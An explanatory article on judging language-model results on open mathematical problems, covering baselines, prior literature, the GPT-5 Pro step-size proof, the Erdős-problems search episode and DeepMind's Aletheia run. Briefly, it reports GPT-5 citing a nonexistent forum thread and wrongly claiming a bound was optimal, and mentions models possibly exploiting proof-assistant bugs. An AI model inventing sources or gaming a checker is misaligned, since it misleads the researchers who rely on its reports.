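# Evaluating language models on open research problems: known bounds, repeated runs and self-reported results

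## Open problems as a test of language models

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. Some have been famous, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers that dates from 1859 and was settled only in November 2026. Most others interest only a few specialists. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text, code and mathematical arguments in reply to a prompt. Since about 2023, their developers have been trying them on open problems and announcing that a model has improved a known bound or settled a conjecture (a statement proposed as true but not proved). Evaluators have also gathered open problems into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing many systems. In both cases, somebody has to decide whether the output is real research progress,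 which involves several smaller decisions.

### What an answer can look like

An answer to an open problem can be a better bound on an unknown quantity, an object or formula that anyone can check, or a proof or disproof of a statement.

A small puzzle shows how bounds work. The task is to find the shortest ruler with five marks at whole-number positions, starting at 0, such that every pair of marks is a different distance apart. Five marks form ten pairs, and ten different positive whole numbers cannot all be below 10, so the ruler must be at least 10 long. This proved minimum is a lower bound. Marks at 0, 1, 4, 9 and 11 give the distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. None repeats, so the shortest ruler is at most 11 long, which is an upper bound. The list of marks is a construction, an explicit object whose existence proves a bound. The gap, meaning the difference between the best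 known upper and lower bounds, is now 1.

Progress means moving a bound closer to the true value, and here one more argument is enough to determine that value. On a ruler of length 10, each distance from 1 to 10 would have to occur exactly once. The four spaces between neighbouring marks would be different whole numbers adding up to 10, so they would be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A distance of 9 is possible only by leaving off a space of 1 at one end, and a distance of 8 only by leaving off a space of 2 at the other. That leaves the orders 1, 3, 4, 2 and 1, 4, 3, 2. The first gives the distance 4 twice (1 + 3, and 4 alone), and the second gives the distance 5 twice (1 + 4, and 3 + 2). So no ruler of length 10 exists, and the lower bound rises to 11, which equals the upper bound.

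Larger versions of the puzzle remain hard. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave models a version with seven rulers of six marks each. No distance may repeat, either on one ruler or between rulers, and the longest ruler should be as short as possible. Each ruler has fifteen pairs of marks, so the same counting gives a lower bound of 7 × 15 = 105. The published upper bound of 112 is the baseline, meaning the best result known before the model's attempt. A model improves on it only by finding a valid set of rulers whose longest is 111 or less.

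In other problems, the goal is to find an object that may not exist. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of the digits 0 to 9 appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of digits exactly once. No one knows whether three of these squares can all be orthogonal to one another, but an example would prove that they can. The object can also be a formula. For example, a physicist may know a constant only as an integral with the value 1.77425... and want an exact expression for it.

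Checking a proof or disproof usually requires someone to follow an argument step by step. But one explicit counterexample is enough to disprove a general conjecture, and checking it may take only a calculation.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

Confirming the five-mark ruler took ten subtractions, but showing that nothing shorter exists took an argument about every possible ruler. Problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check have what Wang and colleagues call a generator-verifier gap. Evaluators look for such problems because a program, called a verifier, can grade proposed solutions by checking whether they meet the stated requirements. One example is in the Open Problems set of *FrontierMath*, a family of mathematics tests that the research group Epoch AI maintains to track AI progress. The task was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots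 have a particular group of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly test any proposed polynomial, but when Epoch AI set the problem, no known technique, including large-scale search, could find one that worked.

Proofs have to be checked by other means, such as Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer checks every step. If the code compiles, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms as written. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, as the mathematician Kit Yates pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026).

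Early in 2026 Epoch AI decided against asking for answers in Lean, because many subfields had no foundations in the language yet and models might have exploited bugs in it. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in September, and by November the company could do the same in 30 hours. Such rapid progress in the tools widens the range of open problems that an evaluator can mark without a panel of experts.

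### Why evaluators moved to open problems

By 2026, the best systems were close to the maximum score on tests with known answers. Yang-Hui He, who helped write the hardest tier of FrontierMath, reports the test's scores in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Each answer in the original test is a single exact number, so it can be checked without reading a proof. When the test launched at the end of 2024, the best systems scored 2%. On the hardest tier, which about thirty invited mathematicians wrote in 2025, the best score rose from around 10% that October to 90% by the summer of 2026. Systems have also done well on tests that require proofs. First Proof (2026), a project that poses research questions with known solutions of at most twelve pages, reported in October 2026 that its best entrant had solved nine out of ten questions and that every question had been solved by at least one system.

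Problems with known answers also risk contamination, meaning that the solution, or much of it, is in the model's training data or in material it can search. The model may then repeat it. Wang and colleagues argue that open problems avoid this, since no training corpus can contain a solution that nobody has found. That is true of complete solutions, but parts of a solution may still be in the training data. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published answer towards recombining known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a given solution falls.

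Open problems also test directly whether models are useful for research. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but mathematicians could not tell from this whether the models would be useful on questions without known answers. The contributors to Epoch AI's set proposed questions from their own research that they wanted to see solved. They estimated that between 2 and 100 mathematicians had seriously attempted each one, and that the best-placed person would need between a week and ten years of full-time work for an even chance of solving it. The contributors warned that these time estimates might be no better than noise.

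Open problems have no answer key, so a model's failure on one is hard to interpret. The object it was looking for may not exist, or may be too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI therefore left out searches for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians generally believe, such as Goldbach's (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), because failure there would be uninformative. It aimed for problems that their contributors thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated. Even so, according to the *FrontierMath* change log, Epoch AI withdrew a problem in September 2026 after losing confidence that a counterexample small enough to check existed.

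Open problems are also poorly suited to comparing models over time. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can look it up, so Epoch AI removes the problem from its list. Because solutions must be easy to check, the selection favors concrete questions over work such as building a new theory. If AI systems are unusually good at problems with easily checked solutions, success on these sets will overstate their ability in other areas of mathematics.

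### From better bounds to the Riemann hypothesis

The early systems tried to improve known bounds, a task where a program can score every attempt. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to evolve computer programs, some of which built larger cap sets (collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line) than anyone had found. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, applied the approach more widely in 2025. Of 67 mathematical problems, it improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

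General chat models became useful for proofs the same year. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimisation method from 1983 always converges, which had been an open question for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained good steps, and Ryu picked out those steps and fed them back. According to Quanta Magazine, a simplified version took about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full proof took a few more days.

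At the start of 2026, language models still did poorly on harder problems. When Epoch AI gave its first 14 open problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models sometimes recognised that a problem was open and gave up. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced a modest first success on the set, the solution of a 2019 conjecture that its co-author, Will Brian, had rated "moderately interesting".

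Larger results followed within months. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's proposed limit from 1946 on how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July the company's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for more than half a century. Joseph Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who was surprised that the proof is short. Later that month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found by Claude Fable 5. The conjecture said that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse, so one map without such an inverse was enough to refute it,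 and finding that object was also a disproof.

In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* alongside a mass release, which Yang-Hui He puts at 722 papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

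### Where things stand in December 2026

AI systems can settle open problems, including some of the hardest that mathematicians had. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) calls frontier systems superhuman at finding such solutions, and since November that has been hard to dispute for the best results. But announced solutions don't show how often the systems succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator", where the denominator is the number of problems and attempts that the successes came from. Epoch AI, in *About FrontierMath*, gives supplying this denominator as one aim of its fixed set of open problems.

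In the autumn of 2026, Yang-Hui He counted ten of the 49 problems in that set as solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the Erdős problems still open in August 2026 and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean without help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none.

These low scores are compatible with the famous proofs. Bloom chose the 68 problems for interest and difficulty from those left after earlier AI successes, while the famous proofs came largely from unreleased models, often with expert users and without a $300 limit. But the scores are evidence against Bloom's reading of the FrontierMath figures, in which 90% means that AI can solve the generic well-defined research problem nine times in ten. The people who wrote those questions already knew the answers,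 and success on solved problems is weak evidence of how often AI can solve open ones.

### The questions for an assessor

Suppose a developer announces that its model has found a set of seven rulers whose longest is 111, one better than the published 112. An assessor then has several questions to answer.

1. Which earlier bound does the result have to beat? The figure of 112 is the right baseline only if nobody had reached a lower one before the model's attempt.
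2. Was the result already in the literature, or near enough that the model could have read it there?
3. Is it correct? For the rulers, a program can compare all 105 distances. A formula that agrees with a decimal value to twenty places is a weaker case.
4. Does it answer the intended question? This matters most for formal proofs, since a computer can certify a theorem that differs from the one mathematicians had in mind.
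5. How much of the record is due to the model, and how much to the search program, the computing power and the people around it?
6. Do mathematicians count it as an advance? Going from 112 to 111 could be a footnote, or the first use of a method that works for many sizes.
7. Could the model do it again? One attempt from one prompt, the best of a thousand attempts and a week of guided conversation are very different feats.
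8. What did the announcement leave out? The developer may know of failed attempts, costs and human hints that no outsider can see.

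## Which earlier bound has to be beaten: GPT-5 Pro and the gradient-descent step size

On 20 August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the company's GPT-5 Pro model a recent mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main theorem. The model did so with a correct proof. But a revised version of the paper had since appeared, with a stronger theorem than the model's. Whether GPT-5 Pro improved on the known bound therefore depends on which version is the baseline.

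### When is the curve convex?

Gradient descent is a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function f. It starts at some point x₀ and repeatedly steps downhill, against the gradient, which is the direction and rate of steepest increase (for a function of one variable, the slope). Each new point is the old point minus η times the gradient at the old point. The step size η is constant here. If it is too large, the steps overshoot the minimum and may never converge.

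Whether a step size η is too large depends on how fast the gradient, or slope, can change. Between any two points, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them, where L is the smoothness constant. For f(x) = x²/2, the slope at x is x, so L = 1. If f is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and η is below 2/L, a classical theorem guarantees that the values f(x₀), f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on fall towards the minimum without ever rising.

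In March 2025, in the first version of *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025), Guy Barzilai and Ohad Shamir asked when the curve of these values against the number of steps is also convex, meaning that each drop in value is no larger than the one before. If the curve isn't convex, progress can stall and then pick up sharply, and a user who sees the plateau may stop too early. Barzilai and Shamir knew of no earlier work on the question.

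The unknown threshold is the largest number such that every step size up to it gives a convex curve, for any starting point and any convex function with smoothness constant L. A general proof gives a lower bound on the threshold, and a single function with a non-convex curve gives an upper bound. Version 1 contained a proof for step sizes up to 1/L and a counterexample for those between 1.75/L and 2/L. Its conclusion listed the range from 1/L to 1.75/L as open.

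The counterexample uses L = 1 and a function f(x) that equals x²/2 for x up to 1 and x − 1/2 beyond that. It starts at x₀ = −1.8, where f is 1.62.

| Step size | x₁ | x₂ | First drop in value | Second drop in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 1.215 | 0.304 |
| 1.75 | 1.35 | −0.40 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1.9 | 1.62 | −0.28 | 0.50 | 1.08 |

With a step size of 1.9, the first step overshoots the minimum at 0 and lands well up the other side, so the function value falls only a little. The next step lowers it by more than twice as much, so the curve is not convex. At a step size of exactly 1.75 the two drops are equal, and below that this counterexample stops working.

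Version 2 adds a third author, Moslem Zamani, and a stronger theorem. In the text that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in June 2025, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) prove that every step size up to 1.75/L gives a convex curve. This lower bound equals the upper bound, so the question had a complete, peer-reviewed answer two months before Bubeck's experiment.

### The proof up to 1.5/L

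*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the exchange. Bubeck attached the PDF of version 1 and, in a single prompt, asked the model to improve the step-size condition in the main theorem without adding assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, it produced a proof that the curve is convex for every step size up to 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof himself, and it is short enough to follow in full.

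Any point can be the starting point, so we only need to compare the first two drops, D₀ = f(x₀) − f(x₁) and D₁ = f(x₁) − f(x₂). The gradients at x₀ and x₁ are g₀ and g₁, and Δ = g₁ − g₀. The argument can be read as if f had one variable, with gradients as slopes and the products below as ordinary products. With more variables, the products are dot products and |Δ| is a length.

The proof begins with a lower bound on D₀. The graph of a convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. If the slope also differs by Δ between two points, and can change no faster than L allows, then the graph at one point lies above the tangent from the other by at least |Δ|²/(2L). (In one variable, this is the area of a triangle with height |Δ| and base |Δ|/L.) Take the tangent at x₁ and compare it with the graph at x₀. Since x₀ − x₁ = ηg₀, the result is

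(A) D₀ ≥ η g₀·g₁ + |Δ|²/(2L).

The upper bound on D₁ uses only the tangent at x₁. The graph stays above that tangent, so the next step cannot lower the value by more than the tangent falls:

(B) D₁ ≤ η|g₁|².

Subtracting (B) from (A) gives D₀ − D₁ ≥ η g₁·(g₀ − g₁) + |Δ|²/(2L). Here g₀ − g₁ is −Δ, and replacing the other g₁ by g₀ + Δ turns the inequality into

D₀ − D₁ ≥ −η g₀·Δ + (1/(2L) − η)|Δ|².

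It remains to deal with the term −η g₀·Δ, and for this the proof uses a property called cocoercivity. For a convex function with smoothness constant L, the change in gradient times the change in position is at least |Δ|²/L. In one variable the reason is simple. The slope of a convex function never falls as x increases, so the two changes have the same sign, and x has to move by at least |Δ|/L for the slope to change by Δ. In gradient descent the change in position is x₁ − x₀ = −ηg₀, so −η g₀·Δ is at least |Δ|²/L. Therefore

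D₀ − D₁ ≥ (1/L + 1/(2L) − η)|Δ|² = (3/(2L) − η)|Δ|².

For η up to 3/(2L), the right-hand side is never negative, so the second drop is no larger than the first. Cocoercivity accounts for 1/L of this bound, and the extra height above the tangent in (A) accounts for the other 1/(2L).

The proof makes no use of g₂, the gradient at x₂, and this is what separates it from the human proof. Barzilai and colleagues write down three inequalities of the same type as (A), one for each pair among x₀, x₁ and x₂. They multiply the one for x₀ and x₁ by 3/2 and the others by 1/2, and add them up:

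D₀ − D₁ ≥ (3/(4L) − η/2)|Δ|² + (|g₂ − g₁|² + |g₂ − g₀|²)/(4L).

Without the terms in g₂, this would again give the model's bound of 3/(2L). But g₂ cannot be close to both g₀ and g₁ if those two are far apart, and the squares of its distances from them always add up to at least |Δ|²/2. That raises the coefficient of |Δ|² to 7/(8L) − η/2, which is nonnegative for every η up to 7/(4L), or 1.75/L. Bubeck calls the weighting in the human proof clever and describes the model's proof as a more canonical variant of the one in version 1.

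### Progress on version 1, none on version 2

GPT-5 Pro raised the lower bound in version 1 from 1/L to 1.5/L, which closes two thirds of the gap. It did not improve on version 2, whose theorem covers all step sizes up to 1.75/L, so its result is at most a second proof of a weaker statement.

Version 2 has to be the baseline for measuring what mathematics gained in August 2025, but version 1 is a fair baseline for judging whether a model can do this kind of research, provided that the model had no access to anything later. Bubeck chose the paper because a model that could get from version 1 to version 2 could have sped up the discovery, had it been available in March. He thought the paper was too recent to be in the training data, and he found no web searches when he inspected the model's reasoning. The answer is further evidence, since a model that had read version 2 would probably not have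 stopped at 1.5/L.

Even as a test of ability, the experiment gave the model a lot of help. Version 1 supplied the question, a proof to build on, and the fact that no step size above 1.75/L could work. When Bubeck asked for an improvement, he also knew from version 2 that one was possible, which a researcher reading version 1 in March 2025 would have had to guess.

Bubeck estimates that some experts in the field could probably have made this step in hours, and that most would have needed a few days. This is the judgement of one expert, who works for the model's developer and had already seen both proofs, and nobody timed an expert on the problem. The estimate is consistent with the proof, which combines standard inequalities in a few lines.

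### From the August thread to the November paper

Bubeck first reported the experiment on the day he ran it, in a thread on the social network X. In the opening post, he offered it as evidence that GPT-5 Pro can prove new and interesting mathematics. He wrote that he had taken a paper with a clean open problem and that the model had proved a better bound than the paper's. Further down the thread, he explained that version 2 of the paper had closed the gap completely, and he gave this as his only reason for not writing up the model's result as a short paper. The thread therefore included the right baseline, but anyone who read only the opening post would have compared 1.5/L with 1/L and concluded that the model had set a record.

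The account that Bubeck and colleagues published in November opens a chapter titled "Independent rediscovery of known results at the scientific frontier". In it, Bubeck calls the case a warm-up. He says the goal was to find out whether the model could reproduce version 2 from version 1, and that it did not fully succeed. The August thread introduced the same run and proof as progress on an open problem, whereas the November account presents them as a partial success on a problem with a known answer.

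The November description is better, because someone who reads only that version will not be misled about who found the result first. Even "rediscovery" is slightly generous, though, since the known result was 1.75/L and the model found a weaker one.

### The claim about internal models

Bubeck ends his account with a stronger claim. He says that OpenAI's internal models, which can reason for a few hours, derived the optimal 1.75/L when given only the question, without version 1.

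The published proof and counterexample show that 1.75/L is the right answer, but readers have to take almost everything else on trust. Bubeck does not name these models, print a proof or prompt, or say how many attempts they made. For GPT-5 Pro, however, anyone can check the proof above and try the same prompt on the same PDF.

He also does not say whether the internal models could search the web, or when their training data ended. This matters more here than for GPT-5 Pro, because the full answer had been public for months. The journal version had appeared in June, and by September the abstract of Le's *Convexity of Optimization Curves* (2025) cited 1.75/L as a known and tight threshold. Printing the models' proof would let readers compare it with the published one. The November paper gives outsiders no way to tell whether these models solved the problem unaided, though after the results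 of 2026 it is easy to believe that a model could.

### Searching for the current bound

A baseline is stale if somebody has already improved on it. Preprints make it easy to use a stale baseline by mistake, because the servers keep old versions available and a saved PDF doesn't show that a newer one exists. Bubeck knew about version 2 and used version 1 on purpose, but an evaluator who had downloaded the paper in March could have announced the same result in August without knowing about version 2.

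The search should start with every version of the paper that contains the bound, including the journal version, and then cover the papers that cite it. In autumn 2025, Le's abstract would have been enough to correct the baseline. Theses, recorded talks and researchers' web pages are also worth checking, because specialists often know of a result before there is a paper to cite. Specialists can also overlook a published solution for years, and finding one requires a wider search than this.

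*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines on AI and mathematics that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026. Because automated tools are bad at attributing ideas, the declaration recommends that mathematicians actively try to find and credit earlier sources, and state openly where they could not. The same rule would work well for baselines. Researchers announcing a result could state where they looked for earlier bounds and what they left unsearched.

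### The database of optimization constants

For some families of problems, mathematicians keep public tables of the best known bounds. Terence Tao introduced one in a blog post on 22 January 2026 and maintains it with Damek Davis and Paata Ivanisvili under the name *Optimization Constants in Mathematics* (2026). It lists the best known lower and upper bounds for constants with an active research literature, and anyone can submit an update. An early copy went up to constant number 40. By June the page, described as *A curated collection of optimization constants*, had reached number 84 and included a dated log of changes and links to other record tables, such as those for error-correcting codes and sphere packings.

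The maintainers review each submission for minimal plausibility and replicability but do not certify new claims, and they warn researchers to check the cited source before relying on a figure. If a bound has had very little verification, they mark it with an asterisk and put it in brackets beside the established one. They may change this status later, for instance when a journal publishes the paper.

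The Chvátal–Sankoff constant is an example. It is the average length of the longest common subsequence of two long random binary strings, divided by the strings' length. A common subsequence is a series of digits that appears in both strings in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The table gives a lower bound of 0.792665992 and, in brackets with an asterisk, 0.79970; its log entry is dated 4 March 2026 and labelled "unverified". If a model now proved a lower bound of 0.795, it would beat the established bound but not the unverified one, which may still be correct. A careful announcement would give both comparisons.

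Bounds can move within days. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, under which the exponent in the growth of the number of unit distances would be 1. The database's June table lists 1.014 as the established lower bound on this exponent, alongside an unverified bound of 1.03583 from 25 May.

The table can also lag behind the literature. One of its entries, the Erdős minimum overlap constant, concerns ways of splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups. For each split, one can count how many pairs, with one number from each group, have each possible difference. The constant describes how small the largest count can be, as a share of n, when n is large. Erdős proved a lower bound of 1/4 in 1955, which was raised to about 0.35639 in a result published in 1966 and to 0.379005 by White in 2022. In June 2026 *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex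 Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) reported an improvement on White's figure, but the database's copy from that month still had 0.379005.

The page is sometimes inconsistent. In the early copy, the table gave 0.50057 as the best upper bound for constant 11b, but a news item below it reported that four mathematicians had shown the constant to be exactly 0.5, "paper coming soon". In the June copy, the log lists an "improved" upper bound of 1.503871 for constant 1a, presumably by mistake, since the table had held the better value 1.5029 since January and gave 1.502862 by June. The database is still a quick way to find the figure to beat and the people who have worked on it, but the baseline should come from the source behind the entry.

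Four days after Tao's post, Pernegger (2026) suggested on the Lean community's forum writing the constants' definitions and best known bounds in Lean. Pernegger expected most of them to be harder to formalise than Erdős's problems. Precise definitions would at least prevent people from comparing bounds on two slightly different quantities.

Many bounds are not in any table. For example, the June list does not include the convexity threshold from Bubeck's experiment. The database has an entry called "Gradient Descent Exponent", but that is a different constant.

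### Fixing the date and asking the authors

Because records change, a baseline needs a date as well as a value. The upper bound on the minimum overlap constant was 0.380876 in the January table and 0.380868 in the log entry for 21 April. A model that produced 0.380870 would have beaten the listed bound in March but not in May.

An evaluator can avoid arguments about which bound has to be beaten by recording the best known value, with its source, version and date, before the run starts and not changing the record afterwards. A second search just before the announcement will show whether anyone has improved the bound since. If someone has, the evaluator can report an improvement on the recorded value and cite the newer result beside it.

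The benchmark *SqueezeBench* (2026) follows part of this practice by giving 21 September 2026 as the date its authors consulted online record tables. One of these is the Covering Repository, which took in the data of an older table, the La Jolla Covering Repository, up to March 2026. When one table takes in another's data, it is safest to check both sites.

The quickest way to check which bound is current is often to write to the people who hold the record or maintain the table. *New lower bounds for binary constant-weight codes* (2026) announced two new records in July 2026. One is a code of 2,979 strings of 23 binary digits, each with exactly ten 1s, in which any two strings differ in at least six places. The author submitted both codes to Andries Brouwer, who maintains the reference table for such codes and so was well placed to notice an earlier one that was just as good. Brouwer verified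 them independently, updated the table and contributed improvements, which the author records in a closing note.

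## Whether the result was already in the literature

A search for the current bound sometimes finds a complete solution, published decades ago, to a problem that everyone involved had believed was open. The model's answer then adds at most a second proof. This happened repeatedly when people began trying language models on Paul Erdős's problems.

### How a solved problem stays open

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed questions throughout them. Thomas Bloom collects these questions on a website, Erdős Problems, which at the end of October 2025 listed 1,105 of them, 685 as open. According to Bubeck and colleagues, "open" means in practice that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and not found one.

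A literature search can miss an existing solution for mundane reasons. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper full of other questions. About 700 later papers cite it, and any of them might contain the answer. A 1984 paper settles Problem 515, which asks about certain integrals of complex functions, but it uses the vocabulary of a more general theory and does not mention Erdős or his question. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it relies on an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer who summarised the 1961 paper for MathSciNet, a standard database of mathematical literature, overlooked the remark.

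People sometimes solve an open problem without realizing it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, trace the answer to Problem 1089 to an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed it.

### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician then at Columbia University, gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page for Problem 339, and the model found the published solution on the first query. According to Scientific American, Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI, and the two looked for more. They gave the model a link to a problem or a picture of it and instructed it to search the internet for a solution even though the website called the problem open. They ended up with published solutions to ten problems.

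The trouble started when OpenAI staff described this on X. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. The claim that the problems were "previously unsolved" was false, and it rules out reading "found" as "found in a paper".

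Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references he had not known about. He explained that "open" on his site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reported that the criticism led the researchers to retract or amend their claims.

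Some of the criticism was also unfair. Sawhney and Sellke had asked the model for published solutions, and it supplied the references. Weil's post then presented the results of that literature search as ten discoveries. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, instead blamed the model, writing that it had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own.

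The search was useful. It corrected the status of ten problems that people might otherwise have spent months on, and some of the papers would have been very hard to find by keyword. In one case GPT-5 also supplied a missing step, an easy one that no search engine would have supplied. A partial version of Problem 750 asks for a certain kind of infinite graph in which any m vertices include at least (1/2 − ε)m with no edges among them, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The paper GPT-5 found proves instead that any m vertices include (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with no edges inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of these, or (1/2 − ε/2)m, which is enough.

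After this, Bloom, Tao and others began to post failed searches as well, in which a model had looked for a solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call a failed search a "soft certificate" that the problem is really open. Its reliability depends on how well the model searches, and a search can easily miss remarks like the one from 1981.

### Retrieving, recombining and rediscovering

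A model can reach a correct answer to a supposedly open problem in three ways, which an assessor needs to distinguish. It may retrieve a known solution from the web or its training data. It may recombine known techniques into a proof that nobody has published. Or it may independently work out something that was already known. Only recombination adds a new result, but independent rediscovery is equally good evidence of what the model can do.

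Problem 728, on when one product of factorials divides another, is a case of recombination. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026, and people who then searched the literature found similar results with similar proofs but not the result itself. According to Tao, this was unusual at the time, since in most earlier cases somebody later found an existing solution. He thought one reason was that Erdős had misstated the question and mathematicians had worked out what he probably meant only a few months before the proof, so there had been little time for anyone to solve it. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the AI result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones.

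Problem 397 shows how hard it can be to recognise a rediscovery. An agent built on Google's Gemini found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a system called Aristotle, later found the same one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that the question was then found to have been Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues had found no sign in the Gemini agent's reasoning log that it had taken the solution from a source. Such a log can show that a model did not look something up during the run, but not what it absorbed in training, and one would expect training data to include old competition problems.

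### Clique-avoiding codes

OpenAI's November 2025 paper includes a case of this kind, titled "a cautionary tale". It comes from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had been curious for years about an unpublished question on error-correcting codes.

The question can be put in terms of graphs on n labelled points. Some of these graphs serve as checks, and a graph passes a check if the two share an even number of edges. A clique is a set of at least two points with every pair joined. How many checks are needed for every clique to fail at least one? For three points, the triangle is enough as the only check, because it shares one edge with any single edge and three with itself, and both numbers are odd.

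In general, n checks are enough. There are fewer than 2ⁿ cliques, and each passes n randomly chosen checks with probability 1/2ⁿ, so on average fewer than one clique passes them all. Some choice of n checks therefore rules out every clique. GPT-5 found this upper bound right away. It then wrongly argued that the bound was essentially the best possible, and cited an online forum thread that did not exist.

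When Guruswami and Gopalan objected, the model produced a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. A set of points is described by n variables, each equal to 1 if its point is in the set and 0 if not. The number of edges that the set's clique shares with a check is a sum of products of two variables, so the condition for passing a check is a quadratic equation modulo 2. One more equation, which is linear, requires the set to have an even number of points. For r checks, the degrees of these equations add up to 2r + 1. If this total is less than n, the number of solutions is even by the Chevalley–Warning theorem. The empty set is always a solution, so there would be another, a set of at least two points whose clique passes every check. To prevent this, 2r + 1 must be at least n.

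Working without GPT-5, the two researchers then found a construction that matches this lower bound, which gave them an exact answer. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was exactly his.

The theorem was Alon's, and they concluded that the model had apparently reproduced his proof without recognising its source. That is likely but not certain. The model stumbled a good deal before reaching the proof, and on other attempts it set up the same equations but derived only a weaker bound, which could also happen to someone working the proof out afresh.

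When asked in a fresh query after the discovery whether it knew anything about the question, GPT-5 Pro gave the exact answer and cited Alon's paper, including the theorem number. The same family of models had not mentioned the paper when asked for a proof. Asking for sources in a separate session takes one prompt, and it would probably have alerted Guruswami and Gopalan to the paper earlier.

### From 700 problems to five new answers

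The best figures on how often an apparently new solution is already in the literature come from Google DeepMind. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, did the first round of filtering, and people did the rest of the filtering.

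| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question that Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers with no earlier solution found | 5 |

The fall from 63 to 13 concerns the wording of the problems rather than the literature. Of the 13 good answers, eight were to "open" problems that somebody had already solved. Five of these just pointed to a published solution, and three were proofs that Aletheia seemed to have found on its own but that were already in print.

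Of the remaining five, only two are complete solutions, and the other three each settle one part of a problem with several parts. One of the complete solutions, to Problem 652, follows immediately from published results. The team once counted nine new answers, but the number fell as they searched further and showed the solutions to outside experts, each time because of an earlier paper, not a mistake in the proof. Searching the literature took longer than any other stage of the project, including checking the proofs.

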